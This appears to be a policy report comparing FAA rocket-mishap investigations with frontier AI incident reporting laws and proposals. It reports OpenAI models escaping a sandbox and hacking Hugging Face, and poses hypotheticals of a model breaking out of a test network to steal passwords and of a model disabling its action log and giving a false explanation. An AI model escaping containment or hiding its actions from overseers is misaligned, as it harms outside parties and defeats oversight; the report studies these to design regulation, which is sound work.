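# Operator-led mishap investigations and regulator approval as a model for frontier AI incidents

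## Rocket launch licensing and frontier AI incidents

When a commercial rocket fails in the United States, the company that launched it usually investigates the failure, overseen by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and commercial spaceflight. Rockets of that type stay grounded until the FAA accepts the findings or decides on other evidence that another flight would not endanger the public. Companies that build the most capable AI models now have failures to investigate too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Such incidents raise the question of whether an AI developer should investigate its own serious incidents and need a regulator's approval before it resumes. American launch companies have worked under both arrangements since at least 2000, which provides a record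 to examine.

### What the FAA licenses

Congress put commercial launches under the Department of Transportation in 1984. The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation took over the role in 1995, and in 1998, according to the FAA's history, Congress told it to license reentries (returns from space) as well. Since March 2026, a single rule, Part 450, has governed all licensing. One licence can now cover multiple missions, vehicle configurations and launch sites, and the FAA (2026) counted 14 such licences when it announced the change.

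An FAA launch licence permits an operation but does not certify the rocket's design. For an airliner, by contrast, the manufacturer must show the FAA that the design meets safety standards before the aircraft can carry passengers. FAA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that their concern in licensing launches is the "uninvolved public", meaning people who take no part in a launch but could be hurt by it (*FAA Should Improve Its Mishap Investigation Process*, 2023). They do not try to ensure that a mission succeeds or that a satellite reaches orbit. If something goes wrong, they want the operation to "fail safely".

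Even the people on board fall largely outside this protection. Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from regulating their safety, so the operator must tell them about the hazards and get their written consent, according to the FAA's answers about its role. This arrangement therefore allows a test rocket to blow up, provided the wreckage comes down where nobody is.

Rocket launches have a good record on injuries to bystanders. GAO counted mishaps on 50 of 433 launches between 2000 and mid-January 2023, about 12 per cent. None killed or seriously injured a member of the public or caused significant damage to the public's property. One mishap, on a 2014 test flight of the spaceplane SpaceShipTwo, killed a crew member.

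Whether a launch failed safely, though, depends on whether one counts only the people hurt or also those exposed to danger. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), in *We’re Too Close to the Debris*, used flight data to trace what happened when Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is developing, exploded twice in three months over busy airspace. The FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" disruption, but pilots had to change course at short notice to avoid falling debris. The pilot of one jet, which was carrying 283 passengers and running low on fuel, declared an emergency and flew through a designated debris zone to reach an airport. The government did not try to suspend or revoke Starship's licence.

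### From a failure to the next flight

The FAA calls a failure a mishap if it has any of nine listed outcomes, which range from a death to a launch that simply did not go as planned. What follows, as set out in the FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap*, comes down to five steps:

1. Report. The operator, meaning the licensed company, notifies the FAA, preserves data and wreckage, and files a preliminary written report within five days.
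2. Investigate. The operator follows a mishap plan that the FAA approved in advance, and the FAA oversees the work.
3. Find the cause. The investigators look past the part that broke to the root cause, the underlying reason that the failure could happen.
4. Correct. The operator makes changes to stop the failure from recurring.
5. Obtain permission to fly. The FAA accepts the final report, or it allows flights to resume while the investigation continues.

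The FAA may also conduct the second step, the investigation, itself. GAO found that the agency had instead left the investigation to the operator in every case where the FAA had the lead.

New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket, went from mishap to accepted findings in about a month. On its third flight, in April 2026, its upper stage malfunctioned during a second engine burn and stranded the payload in a low orbit. The FAA grounded the rocket, and some feared the process would take months, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. The FAA declared the mishap on 19 April and announced on 22 May that it accepted the company's findings, according to ISS Tracker's *FAA requires mishap investigation into latest Starship launch*.

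Blue Origin's short public statement, in Behind the Black's *FAA clears New Glenn for launch*, attributes the failure to an abnormal "thermal condition" before the burn, which left one engine short of thrust. That is the proximate, or immediate, cause. The company did not explain in that statement why the condition arose. The case also shows that the rules reach further than the office's stated concern, since the failure grounded the rocket even though it happened in space, far from any bystander.

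On the day the FAA announced New Glenn's clearance, SpaceX launched the twelfth Starship test. The upper stage splashed down softly in its target area in the Indian Ocean, but the booster came down hard and uncontrolled in the Gulf. Five days later the FAA ordered SpaceX to lead an investigation and complete it before Flight 13, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The interruption was short, and SpaceX had flown Flight 15 by 21 November. Daleo (2026) mentions that flight in a report in *Bedford* on the FAA's own use of AI.

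### AI models, tests and users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it by running a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. They guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take a long series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions.

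An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers often run evaluations in a sandbox, a computing environment they have tried to seal off from the outside world. Deployment means putting the model to use, either externally, for customers, or internally, for the developer's own staff. A developer may use a model internally well before the public hears of it.

These terms separate two kinds of AI incident. The Hugging Face break-in came out of research and testing, before any customer was involved. OpenAI responded with a self-imposed two-week pause in parts of its training, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). In mid-August, some of its largest training runs were still on hold while the company tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

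*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists these incidents among users: a $25.6 million scam that used AI, explosives attacks planned with AI's help, and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code.

The best-known launch failures are most comparable to AI incidents during testing. Starship's explosions happened on test flights, and GAO found that new rockets fail most often in their first few flights. The launch mishap process also suits testing incidents better because one company designs the test, runs it, holds the records and can stop it. The FAA does not regulate what happens in orbit after a rocket delivers its payload, but a deployed model has no comparable end point. Millions of people may use it at once for months, and when one of them uses it for fraud, an investigator has to examine that user's conduct and the developer's safeguards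 as well as the model.

Even for tests, the comparison between rocket launches and AI is loose. Before a launch, the operator and the FAA can work out where debris might fall and keep ships and aircraft away. An AI developer's closest equivalent to that cleared area is a sandbox, and a model that misbehaves inside one has failed safely in the FAA's sense. But the failure reached Hugging Face, which was a bystander. Nobody could have worked out in advance which company would be affected, because a model that gets onto the internet can reach almost any connected machine.

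### Aviation as a model for AI regulation

Nobody appears to have proposed the launch mishap process itself as a template for AI. Existing proposals draw on aviation regulation more broadly, usually the regulation of aircraft. The most prominent proponent is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) for regulating AI through agencies like the FAA. He compares frontier models to airplanes and argues that they should undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fall short. This is closer to certifying a product than to licensing a launch. Regulators would assess whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas the mishap process begins after something has gone wrong.

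Anthropic published a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), alongside the essay. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results, issue a risk report at least every six months, and have an independent evaluator review the report.

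They would also have to tell a government agency about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of a model's weights, or malicious tampering with them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

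On that wording, a model that broke into another company's systems and injured nobody would not obviously count.

Of the five launch steps, the framework requires only the first after an incident, which is a report. The developer does not have to find the cause, and no one has to approve the model's return. The framework's nearest equivalent to grounding a rocket is a power to forbid a developer to deploy further models "until the developer corrects the violations". Those violations are missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a finding that the developer's deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. An incident might lead an evaluator to that finding, but it would not trigger the ban by itself. Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for each remedy.

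OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, gives the government less power. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the proposal would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Khan also observes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, which both companies list among the main risks. This makes it hard to certify models as safe, as regulators do with aircraft. Launch licensing avoids part of this problem because the FAA lets rockets fly without certifying that they are safe. But the FAA still needs a credible estimate of the danger to bystanders, and no such estimate exists for AI.

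*The Frontier Scenario*, a work of fiction by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers a closer match in procedure. It describes an AI company operating under rules the group proposed in August 2026. Federal evaluators find that a model is better at hacking than its developer's own tests had shown. The examiner sends a letter of findings, the company responds within seven days with a plan to fix the problems, and internal use of the model stops in the meantime. The regulator oversees both the correction and the suspension. But the process starts with a test result and doesn't require an accident, and the group took the idea of resident examiners from bank supervision.

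*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that treats the FAA and the US nuclear regulator as possible models for AI governance, and that draws on both industries' investigations for lessons about AI accidents and near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator would need, including activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency investigate the cause of an incident and then have the power to require improvements from every relevant AI provider, including those not involved in the incident.

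The nearest precedent is an older framework, *Deployment Corrections* (2023), for developers that have to restrict or withdraw a model after release. It recommends a process for authorising re-deployment and a follow-up to investigate the root cause and why the developer's own risk assessment missed the problem. These recommendations roughly match the third and fifth launch steps, but they are advice to developers and lack the FAA's legal force.

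Some of this literature gives reasons against the launch model. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues from aviation that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate bodies, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline accidents, whereas launch operators investigate most of their own mishaps.

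David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", has a broader objection. He has dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, and predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage. Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers compete vigorously under safety rules. The complaint about queues applies mainly to approval before release. A rule modelled on launch mishaps would delay only a developer that had already had a serious incident, and the FAA maintains that the operator, not the agency, sets the pace of an investigation.

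Launch companies do have to wait earlier in the process, for the licence itself, which took the FAA 93 days on average in the two years to September 2025. An AI version could omit the licence, as Anthropic's framework does for developers. But the FAA can require a mishap plan because companies need a licence to launch and can't get one without the plan. Without a licence requirement, Congress would have to tie the duty to have a plan to something else, most obviously size thresholds like Anthropic's.

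## What must be reported, and what starts an investigation

A failed launch must be investigated only if the event fell within the activity the FAA had licensed and produced one of the nine outcomes that define a mishap. An explosion outside the licensed activity is not a mishap, however large. The new AI reporting laws also combine a scope with a list of qualifying events, but unlike the launch rules, they mostly apply only after serious harm has occurred.

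### The nine outcomes

The definition appears in eCFR's *Part 401—Organization and Definitions*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. An event, or a series of events, is a mishap if it results in any of the following:

1. a death or serious injury;
2. a malfunction of a safety-critical system, meaning one whose proper working is essential to public safety;
3. a failure of the operator's safety organisation, operations or procedures;
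4. a high risk of serious or fatal injury to crew, passengers or the public;
5. substantial damage to property unconnected with the launch;
6. unplanned substantial damage to property connected with it;
7. unplanned permanent loss of the vehicle;
8. hazardous debris landing outside the planned landing site or the designated hazard area;
9. failure to complete the launch or reentry as planned.

Only the first outcome requires that somebody be hurt. The FAA wrote the fourth to cover what aviation calls near misses, according to its guidance to operators, *Part 450 Mishap Plan* (2021). The agency would count a flight safety system that did not activate when commanded under the second, and a safety official who failed to call a hold when launch conditions had been violated under the third. The seventh covers a rocket lost over empty land, because an unexplained fault could endanger people on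 a later flight.

The FAA judges for itself whether a risk was high or damage substantial. Other outcomes depend on what the operator has already filed. Each licence applicant must list its safety-critical systems, and the FAA treats a malfunction of any listed system as a mishap. The ninth outcome depends on the mission plan. eCFR's *Part 450—Launch and Reentry License Requirements* requires the operator to give the FAA the planned flight path, the places where stages will fall and the point where each payload will be released, at least 60 days before each mission unless the agency agrees to another date. New Glenn's April flight was a mishap presumably because it missed that release point.

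### Reports and evidence

After a mishap that kills or seriously injures someone, the operator must immediately notify the FAA's operations centre in Washington. For any other mishap, it has 24 hours. Telling an FAA inspector at the launch site does not satisfy the rule. The FAA advises operators not to wait until they know more, since they can report an item as unknown.

The five-day written report covers the sequence of events as far as the operator knows it, where the vehicle was meant to go and where it went, where debris fell, any injuries, the estimated cost of damage, the hazardous materials involved and what people did to contain the consequences. The operator must also identify what the failure could mean for similar vehicles, systems or operations, because different companies' rockets may share a component. The report does not have to give the cause, which the investigation determines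 later.

Besides preserving data and wreckage, the operator must keep its records for a period that depends on the outcome. For six of the outcomes (the first five and stray debris), it must keep all related records until any federal investigation has ended and the FAA has released it from the duty. This requirement does not cover the other three outcomes: damage to the operator's own property, loss of the vehicle and an uncompleted mission. Operators must generally keep launch records for three years.

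Operators have more time to report lesser problems. Within 90 days of a launch, the operator must tell the FAA about any anomaly during countdown or flight that was material to public safety, whether or not it amounted to a mishap. The FAA therefore learns of some warning signs without ordering an investigation into each one. An operator that is unsure whether an event qualifies as a mishap is supposed to ask the FAA.

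### Damage agreed in advance

Companies sometimes run tests that they expect may destroy the rocket. Under a provision for "test-induced damage", an operator and the FAA can agree before a test on specific kinds of damage that will not count as a mishap. The operator must submit the test's objectives, limits, expected outcomes and risks, including its best understanding of the uncertainties. The exemption does not apply if anyone dies or is seriously injured, if property unconnected with the activity is damaged, or if hazardous debris leaves the agreed area.

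Starship's ninth test flight, in May 2025, shows how narrowly the FAA applies exceptions to its investigation requirement. SpaceX lost both stages. According to Ex Terra JSC's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9*, the FAA had approved exceptions for a failed grid-fin system, poor engine start-up in the booster's landing burn and a hard booster impact with the water. It decided that one of these covered the loss of the booster. The approved exceptions for the upper stage included engine failure during certain burns and failure of the heat shield or flaps during reentry. None covered the loss of the upper stage, so the FAA ordered an investigation into that stage alone.

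The exception also affects the mishap count. FAA officials told GAO that some of the 50 mishaps it counted might not have qualified under the newer rules. The count could therefore fall because companies have agreed on more of the possible failures in advance, even if rockets fail just as often.

AI developers also run tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a reporting rule has to allow for them. If developers had to report every time they got a model to misbehave in a sandbox, they would have a reason to test less. One answer, based on the launch exception, is for developers to agree a test's limits with the regulator beforehand and lose the exemption if the consequences reach an outsider.

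### Two explosions outside the licence

In April 2019 a SpaceX vehicle exploded during a ground test, but the FAA did not treat the explosion as a mishap. According to GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), the FAA reasoned that the test was not preparation for a particular launch, because SpaceX was testing vehicles generally and nobody yet knew which one would fly. FAA officials added that once a company has identified a vehicle for flight, the licence does cover its pre-flight activities.

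That reasoning is hard to apply to the explosion of a New Glenn rocket at Cape Canaveral on 28 May 2026. Blue Origin was running a static fire, a test in which the engines ignite while the rocket stays on the pad. The blast destroyed the rocket and damaged the company's only orbital launch site, but nobody was hurt. The FAA said that the test "was not within the scope of FAA licensed activities" (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral*, 2026), so it did not class the explosion as a mishap or open an investigation. In April, the agency had grounded New Glenn after one missed its intended orbit.

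FAA's *Blue Origin New Glenn* confirms that Blue Origin had a licence to launch New Glenn from that pad, and this rocket was due to carry a batch of satellites as soon as 4 June. Under Part 450, a launch begins with the start of hazardous pre-flight operations that may threaten the public, such as loading propellant. Together with what FAA officials had told GAO, these facts suggest that the test should have been covered.

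The FAA gave no reason in its brief statement. The licence may have excluded static fires, since applicants describe their ground operations and the FAA decides which to authorise. Or the agency may have thought the test posed no threat to the public, as it did mention that air traffic was unaffected. Either explanation would fit the rules, but outsiders cannot tell which is right.

Blue Origin still investigated the explosion. In August its chief executive, Dave Limp, traced it to the main oxygen valve on one of the rocket's BE-4 engines and announced a modification, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). Blue Origin will also modify the BE-4 engines that a competitor, United Launch Alliance, uses on its Vulcan rocket. If the FAA had classed the explosion as a mishap, Blue Origin would have had to address the consequences for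 similar vehicles within five days and report its findings on the cause to the agency. Instead, the public learned the cause from a social media post more than two months after the explosion.

AI rules could easily have the same gap. A duty that began only when a developer released a model would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Drafters would need to name the activities the rules apply to, such as training runs, security evaluations and internal use of agents, and state when each begins and ends.

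### AI reporting laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

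The four kinds of incident in California's law resemble those in Anthropic's proposed federal framework, but the law counts stealing or tampering with a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Only one of the four, a model's deception of its developer, can qualify without any harm. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

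Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It would have counted a critical failure of technical controls, the escape of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, provided the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definition into line with California's, removing a provision close to the FAA's second outcome, the malfunction of a safety-critical system.

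The European Union's AI Act defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

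A voluntary code of practice gives the details of the legal duty. Companies that sign it agree to file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, then updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also agree to analyse the root cause. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, still have the legal duty and must show in some other way that they comply.

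| | FAA launch rules | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| **Who reports** | The licensed operator | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of models with systemic risk |
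| **What counts** | Any of nine outcomes | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Largely the same four | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
| **First deadline** | Immediately for death or serious injury, otherwise 24 hours; written report in five days | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the code: two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
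| **Near misses** | Yes | Only dangerous deception of the developer | As in California | Not alone, but the code asks for related near-miss data with a report |
| **Internal use and tests** | Only activity within the licence | Internal use covered; tests designed to provoke deception excluded from that category | As in California | Unclear before a model reaches the EU market |
| **Cause analysis** | Required | Not required | Not required | Required under the code |

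California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The FAA requires more than that within five days of a mishap, while California gives developers up to 15 days. A state official could learn that a model had deceived its developer without learning why, or whether other models trained in the same way might do it too.

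California's exclusion for tests also gives developers more discretion than the launch exception does. A developer can say after an evaluation that it was designed to elicit deception, without having filed anything in advance. By contrast, before Starship flew, SpaceX had to name the failures it was prepared to accept.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim identify seven choices in designing such a system: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report. The launch rules and the state AI laws differ most over whether harm must have occurred and what happens after a report. A launch report starts an investigation that the operator must finish, whereas a developer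 that files a report in California does not have to do anything further. California will publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year from 2027.

Wei and Heim also examine nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discuss how compulsory reports above a threshold can work alongside voluntary channels. That combination would suit AI. If every odd action by an agent had to be reported, the receiving office would get more reports than it could handle, but California's threshold is so high that the office may learn very little before a disaster.

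### Finding an AI incident

All these duties depend on somebody knowing that the event has happened. A rocket mishap rarely goes unnoticed, because the operator must track the rocket's position and velocity in real time and can compare them with the flight path it filed. The public may also see the explosion.

A general-purpose AI model has no filed plan of that kind, and its failure may look like ordinary work. When a model breaks into a real server during a hacking exercise, it can issue the same commands it would use on a practice target. Developers discovered some of the 2026 break-ins only by searching old transcripts of what their models had done.

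California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so it may never start for a developer that doesn't search its transcripts. The EU code partly addresses this problem. Its signatories agree to monitor their models after release, check sources such as police reports, news and social media, and help users and other outsiders report incidents. California also lets members of the public report directly to the state. But a victim may see only an intrusion from an unfamiliar address, with no sign that an AI model was responsible. The developer usually holds the evidence linking the intrusion to the model, and none of these laws specifies how many transcripts it must search or how often.

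Before some tests, a developer could file something like a flight plan. For a hacking evaluation, the plan could list the machines the model may attack, the network connections left open and the conditions for stopping. Software could then flag traffic to any other machine as a departure from the plan, just as debris outside the hazard area counts as a mishap regardless of the rocket's purpose. This would not work for a general assistant with millions of users, because nobody can list in advance everything it may properly do.

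### Three hypothetical events

No legislature has adopted a launch-style list of reportable events for AI, but parts of it would be easy to adapt. The sandbox and the monitoring system would count as safety-critical systems, the edge of the sandbox would be the boundary of the hazard area, and the test plan would replace the flight plan. Three hypothetical events show where that list and current AI laws would lead to different results.

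Suppose an unreleased model, told to attack a practice network, gets through a misconfigured sandbox and copies passwords from a real company. Nobody is hurt. Under the launch-style list, the developer would have to report this within 24 hours on at least two grounds, as a malfunction of a safety-critical system and as a breach of the boundary. It would probably not be reportable under California's law, because there was no injury, no catastrophe and no deception of the developer. The same is true of New York's law. In Europe, the theft might breach data-protection duties, and the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is unclear whether the duty would apply to a model that was not yet on the market.

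Suppose that a model doing routine programming inside the company switches off the system that records its actions and writes a false explanation. An engineer notices a week later and finds no damage. The launch-style list would cover the disabled monitor. California's law might too, since the model deceived its developer outside a test, but only if the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to judge whether it did. The EU definition would probably not apply, because no harm was done. If an engineer's typing error had disabled the same monitor, the launch-style list would still cover it, but California's law would not.

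The European approach works best for the third event. A released model, working as its developer intended, gives advice that a user follows to poison one person. The death would meet the first launch outcome, but a rule limited to testing and release would not cover it. California's law would not require a report either, because one death is far below its catastrophic threshold and nobody lost control of the model. Under the EU code, the provider would have ten days to report once it knew that the model's advice had contributed to the death.

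## How launch companies investigate their own failures

A launch company has to plan how it will investigate a failure before one happens. If a rocket fails, the company's own engineers gather the evidence, look for the cause and write the report, while FAA staff observe and question them. When outside experts checked a few of these investigations, they found broader causes than the companies had.

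### The plan and the team

The FAA wants a mishap plan to contain procedures detailed enough for its staff to evaluate and for the company to carry out, not just a promise to follow the rules. The plan should assign each job to a post rather than a named person. These jobs include telephoning the FAA, securing the site, documenting the debris and running the investigation. If another organisation operates the launch site, the plan must also divide the work on ground accidents between that organisation and the launch company. To change these procedures later, the company has to apply to modify its licence.

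The current rule developed from the FAA's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019), which proposed merging separate requirements for different vehicles and licences. The rule lets companies choose how they investigate. Much of the practical detail is in FAA guidance, which is voluntary. But the FAA explained at a 2021 workshop that a company relying on the guidance to show that it meets the rule must follow every recommendation in it.

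Before each flight, the company must check that it is ready to carry out the plan. The FAA recommends rehearsals, either as tabletop discussions or full simulations, to expose problems such as slow notification or the loss of perishable data. It also suggests arranging logistics early, including evidence tags, spare batteries, debris storage, and cranes to lift the larger pieces.

The plan should name the positions on the investigation team, including its leader, and explain how the team can add experts. It should also set out how the team will reach decisions and record dissent. An engineer who disagrees with the conclusion can then put the objection in a minority report, which goes to the FAA with everything else.

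SpaceX followed an earlier version of this process in 2015, after a Falcon 9 rocket carrying supplies to the International Space Station broke up just over two minutes into its flight. The company set up a team under its FAA-approved plan and invited the FAA, the US Air Force and its customer, NASA, to take part. A SpaceX employee, Hans Koenigsmann, led the investigation, according to NASA's *SpaceX Details Preliminary Investigation Findings*. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) states that the agency's representative on the team had no vote.

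### Securing the evidence

The team first has to keep the evidence intact. Under the FAA's guidance, generally no one should move debris without the investigating authority's approval, except to rescue people, protect the public or save the wreckage from further damage. Before moving a piece, staff should photograph and measure it and record where it lay. They should never try to fit broken pieces back together, because contact between two fracture surfaces destroys evidence of how the metal broke. The FAA also recommends attaching tags with string, since wire can scratch the debris.

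The company should then lock the evidence away, control access to it and log everyone who handles it. Besides wreckage and flight data, the FAA recommends collecting other evidence, including design drawings, test results, maintenance logs, training records, contracts, correspondence and witness statements. A broken bolt may show how a part failed, but investigators need the paperwork to learn who chose the bolt and whether anyone tested it.

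The flight data caused most of the difficulty in the Falcon 9 investigation. The rocket had sent back more than 3,000 channels of data, and only 0.893 seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the loss of all data, according to SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update*. Engineers spent thousands of hours matching the channels to one another, millisecond by millisecond. NASA's reviewers also criticised SpaceX's new telemetry design. Much of the data about the failure was still in the upper stage's computer and was lost with it.

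An AI developer can store an exact copy of the model involved in an incident and rerun the same test, whereas a launch company cannot refly a rocket that has exploded. The model may behave differently the second time, however, because its output usually varies between runs and the outside systems it reached may have changed. Investigators therefore still need the original logs, which a company can delete without leaving any equivalent of rocket debris for others to find. A plan modelled on those of launch companies would list in advance the logs, model versions and test settings that staff must preserve, and name the position responsible for each.

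### From the broken part to the root cause

The FAA's guidance sets out a sequence for finding the cause of a failure. Investigators decide which systems and what period to examine, build a timeline, and then work through the possible causes using a method they have chosen beforehand. One common method is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and branches into every way it could have happened. The team closes each branch when the evidence rules it out.

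In the Falcon 9 investigation, NASA's reviewers ruled out every possible source of the failure except the upper stage. SpaceX had concluded that a strut inside the stage's liquid oxygen tank snapped and released a bottle of helium. The bottle, buoyant in the oxygen, shot upwards and burst the top of the tank. SpaceX reported that the strut should have withstood 10,000 pounds of force but failed at 2,000.

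NASA also tested rival explanations. One was that liquid oxygen had leaked into the gap around a pipe that ran through the warmer fuel tank, picked up heat and erupted like a geyser. Engineers built a test rig, ran it for two weeks and found that more heat crossed the gap than in an earlier scenario, but not enough to cause an eruption in the time available. By the end, NASA could account for all but nine of 115 unusual readings.

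That work establishes what happened. To find the root cause, the FAA recommends asking "why?" repeatedly until the answer reaches the organisation, an approach known as the five whys. Its own example is a fire in flight:

- The proximate cause is a leak from a loose fuel line.
- The line was loose because a technician had not tightened and secured a nut.
- The technician may have ignored the procedure, or the procedure may have been inadequate.
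- Nobody checked the work afterwards, perhaps because the company did not require an independent check.

Different explanations of a failure call for different repairs. Tightening a loose nut fixes one rocket, while requiring a second person to inspect such work could prevent loose parts throughout the fleet. The FAA therefore defines a root cause as something "primarily associated with organizational factors" whose elimination or change would have prevented the mishap. A mishap can have several root causes.

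A former FAA administrator told GAO that a mishap can destroy the parts that would have revealed its root cause. Investigators may then have to list several credible causes and address each of them.

The company turns its findings into corrective actions and should check afterwards that they work and have not created a new hazard. SpaceX identified 63 corrective actions in its report on the first Starship flight, in April 2023, according to *FAA's launch mishap investigations need a rethink, government report finds*. The FAA recommends a standard format for the final report, covering the facts, the analysis, the findings with their evidence, the recommendations and any minority report.

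### What the FAA does during an investigation

Once the FAA has authorised a company to lead, it sends an email setting out what it expects. The company must follow its approved plan, tell the FAA about meetings and reviews and let staff attend, provide regular updates, open its records and data, and submit its results for review. An FAA coordinator handles the documents. The division of work, as GAO and the FAA describe it, looks like this:

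| Stage | The company | FAA staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Before launch** | Writes and rehearses the mishap plan | Review and approve the plan |
| **First days** | Reports the mishap and secures the evidence | Appoint a coordinator, set expectations and sometimes visit the site |
| **Analysis** | Builds the timeline, runs tests and narrows down the causes | Attend team meetings, review test results, bring in specialists and order further inquiry |
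| **Draft report** | Writes up causes and corrective actions | Comment on the draft and ask for missing findings or analysis |
| **Final report** | Signs and submits the report | Review the report and decide whether to approve it |
| **Corrective actions** | Makes the changes | Monitor the changes, partly through safety inspections |

The FAA can change what an investigation finds by ordering further inquiry. In one investigation, the company found that it had flown a piece of hardware that it had not qualified, meaning that tests had not shown it could withstand flight. The FAA told the company to examine what it could have done differently as an organisation. FAA officials told GAO that the company would probably have discovered the fault before the flight if it had tested the final assembly.

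The FAA's level of involvement in an investigation depends on the mishap and on the company's experience. Officials named three recent cases in which they had been more involved, for reasons such as a problem with a safety system or a company's use of a flight analysis the FAA had not approved. An executive at another company said the FAA had set the broad goal of public safety and let the company organise the investigation as it liked.

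The FAA normally expects to approve the final report by the time it arrives. One launch company called this last review perfunctory because FAA staff had been so closely involved throughout. Early involvement lets the FAA correct a weak investigation while the evidence is fresh. But officials who have followed its reasoning for weeks may be slow to notice what the company has left out, and the FAA had no routine second review by outsiders until 2020.

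The FAA keeps ultimate authority over an investigation when it lets a company lead, and the company must let FAA staff observe any licensed activity. The FAA could also run its own investigation alongside the company's, although field staff told GAO that they could not recall this happening. The company's licence stays active during the investigation, but a separate requirement prevents the company from flying again until it has carried out the corrective actions, unless the FAA approves an earlier return.

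The regulations require the company to investigate any mishap, regardless of who the FAA decides should lead and even if a federal agency is also investigating. A legislature could copy this for AI by requiring the developer to investigate every serious incident, while letting a regulator open its own inquiry at any time.

### GAO's audit

GAO examined this system from November 2021 to December 2023 at the request of members of the House of Representatives. Its auditors analysed FAA data on every licensed launch and every mishap, read investigation reports and conducted 42 interviews. They spoke to officials at four federal agencies, eight of the ten launch companies they had selected, spaceports, an insurer and former officials. GAO cautions that the interviews do not represent the whole industry.

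The 433 flights that GAO examined included 50 mishaps. FAA officials said half of these had occurred in the last three years, as launches became more frequent. The FAA was the lead agency for 49 of the mishaps and had the company run the investigation each time. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Wants FAA To Improve How It Investigates Space Launch Mishaps* notes that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated the other one, the fatal SpaceShipTwo crash.

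The absence of deaths or serious injuries among the public is weak evidence that the investigations were good, because launching over empty sea protects bystanders whether or not the company learns why its rocket failed. A better test would be how often the same kind of failure recurs after a company has reported the cause, but FAA officials told GAO that the agency did not analyse its mishap data in aggregate.

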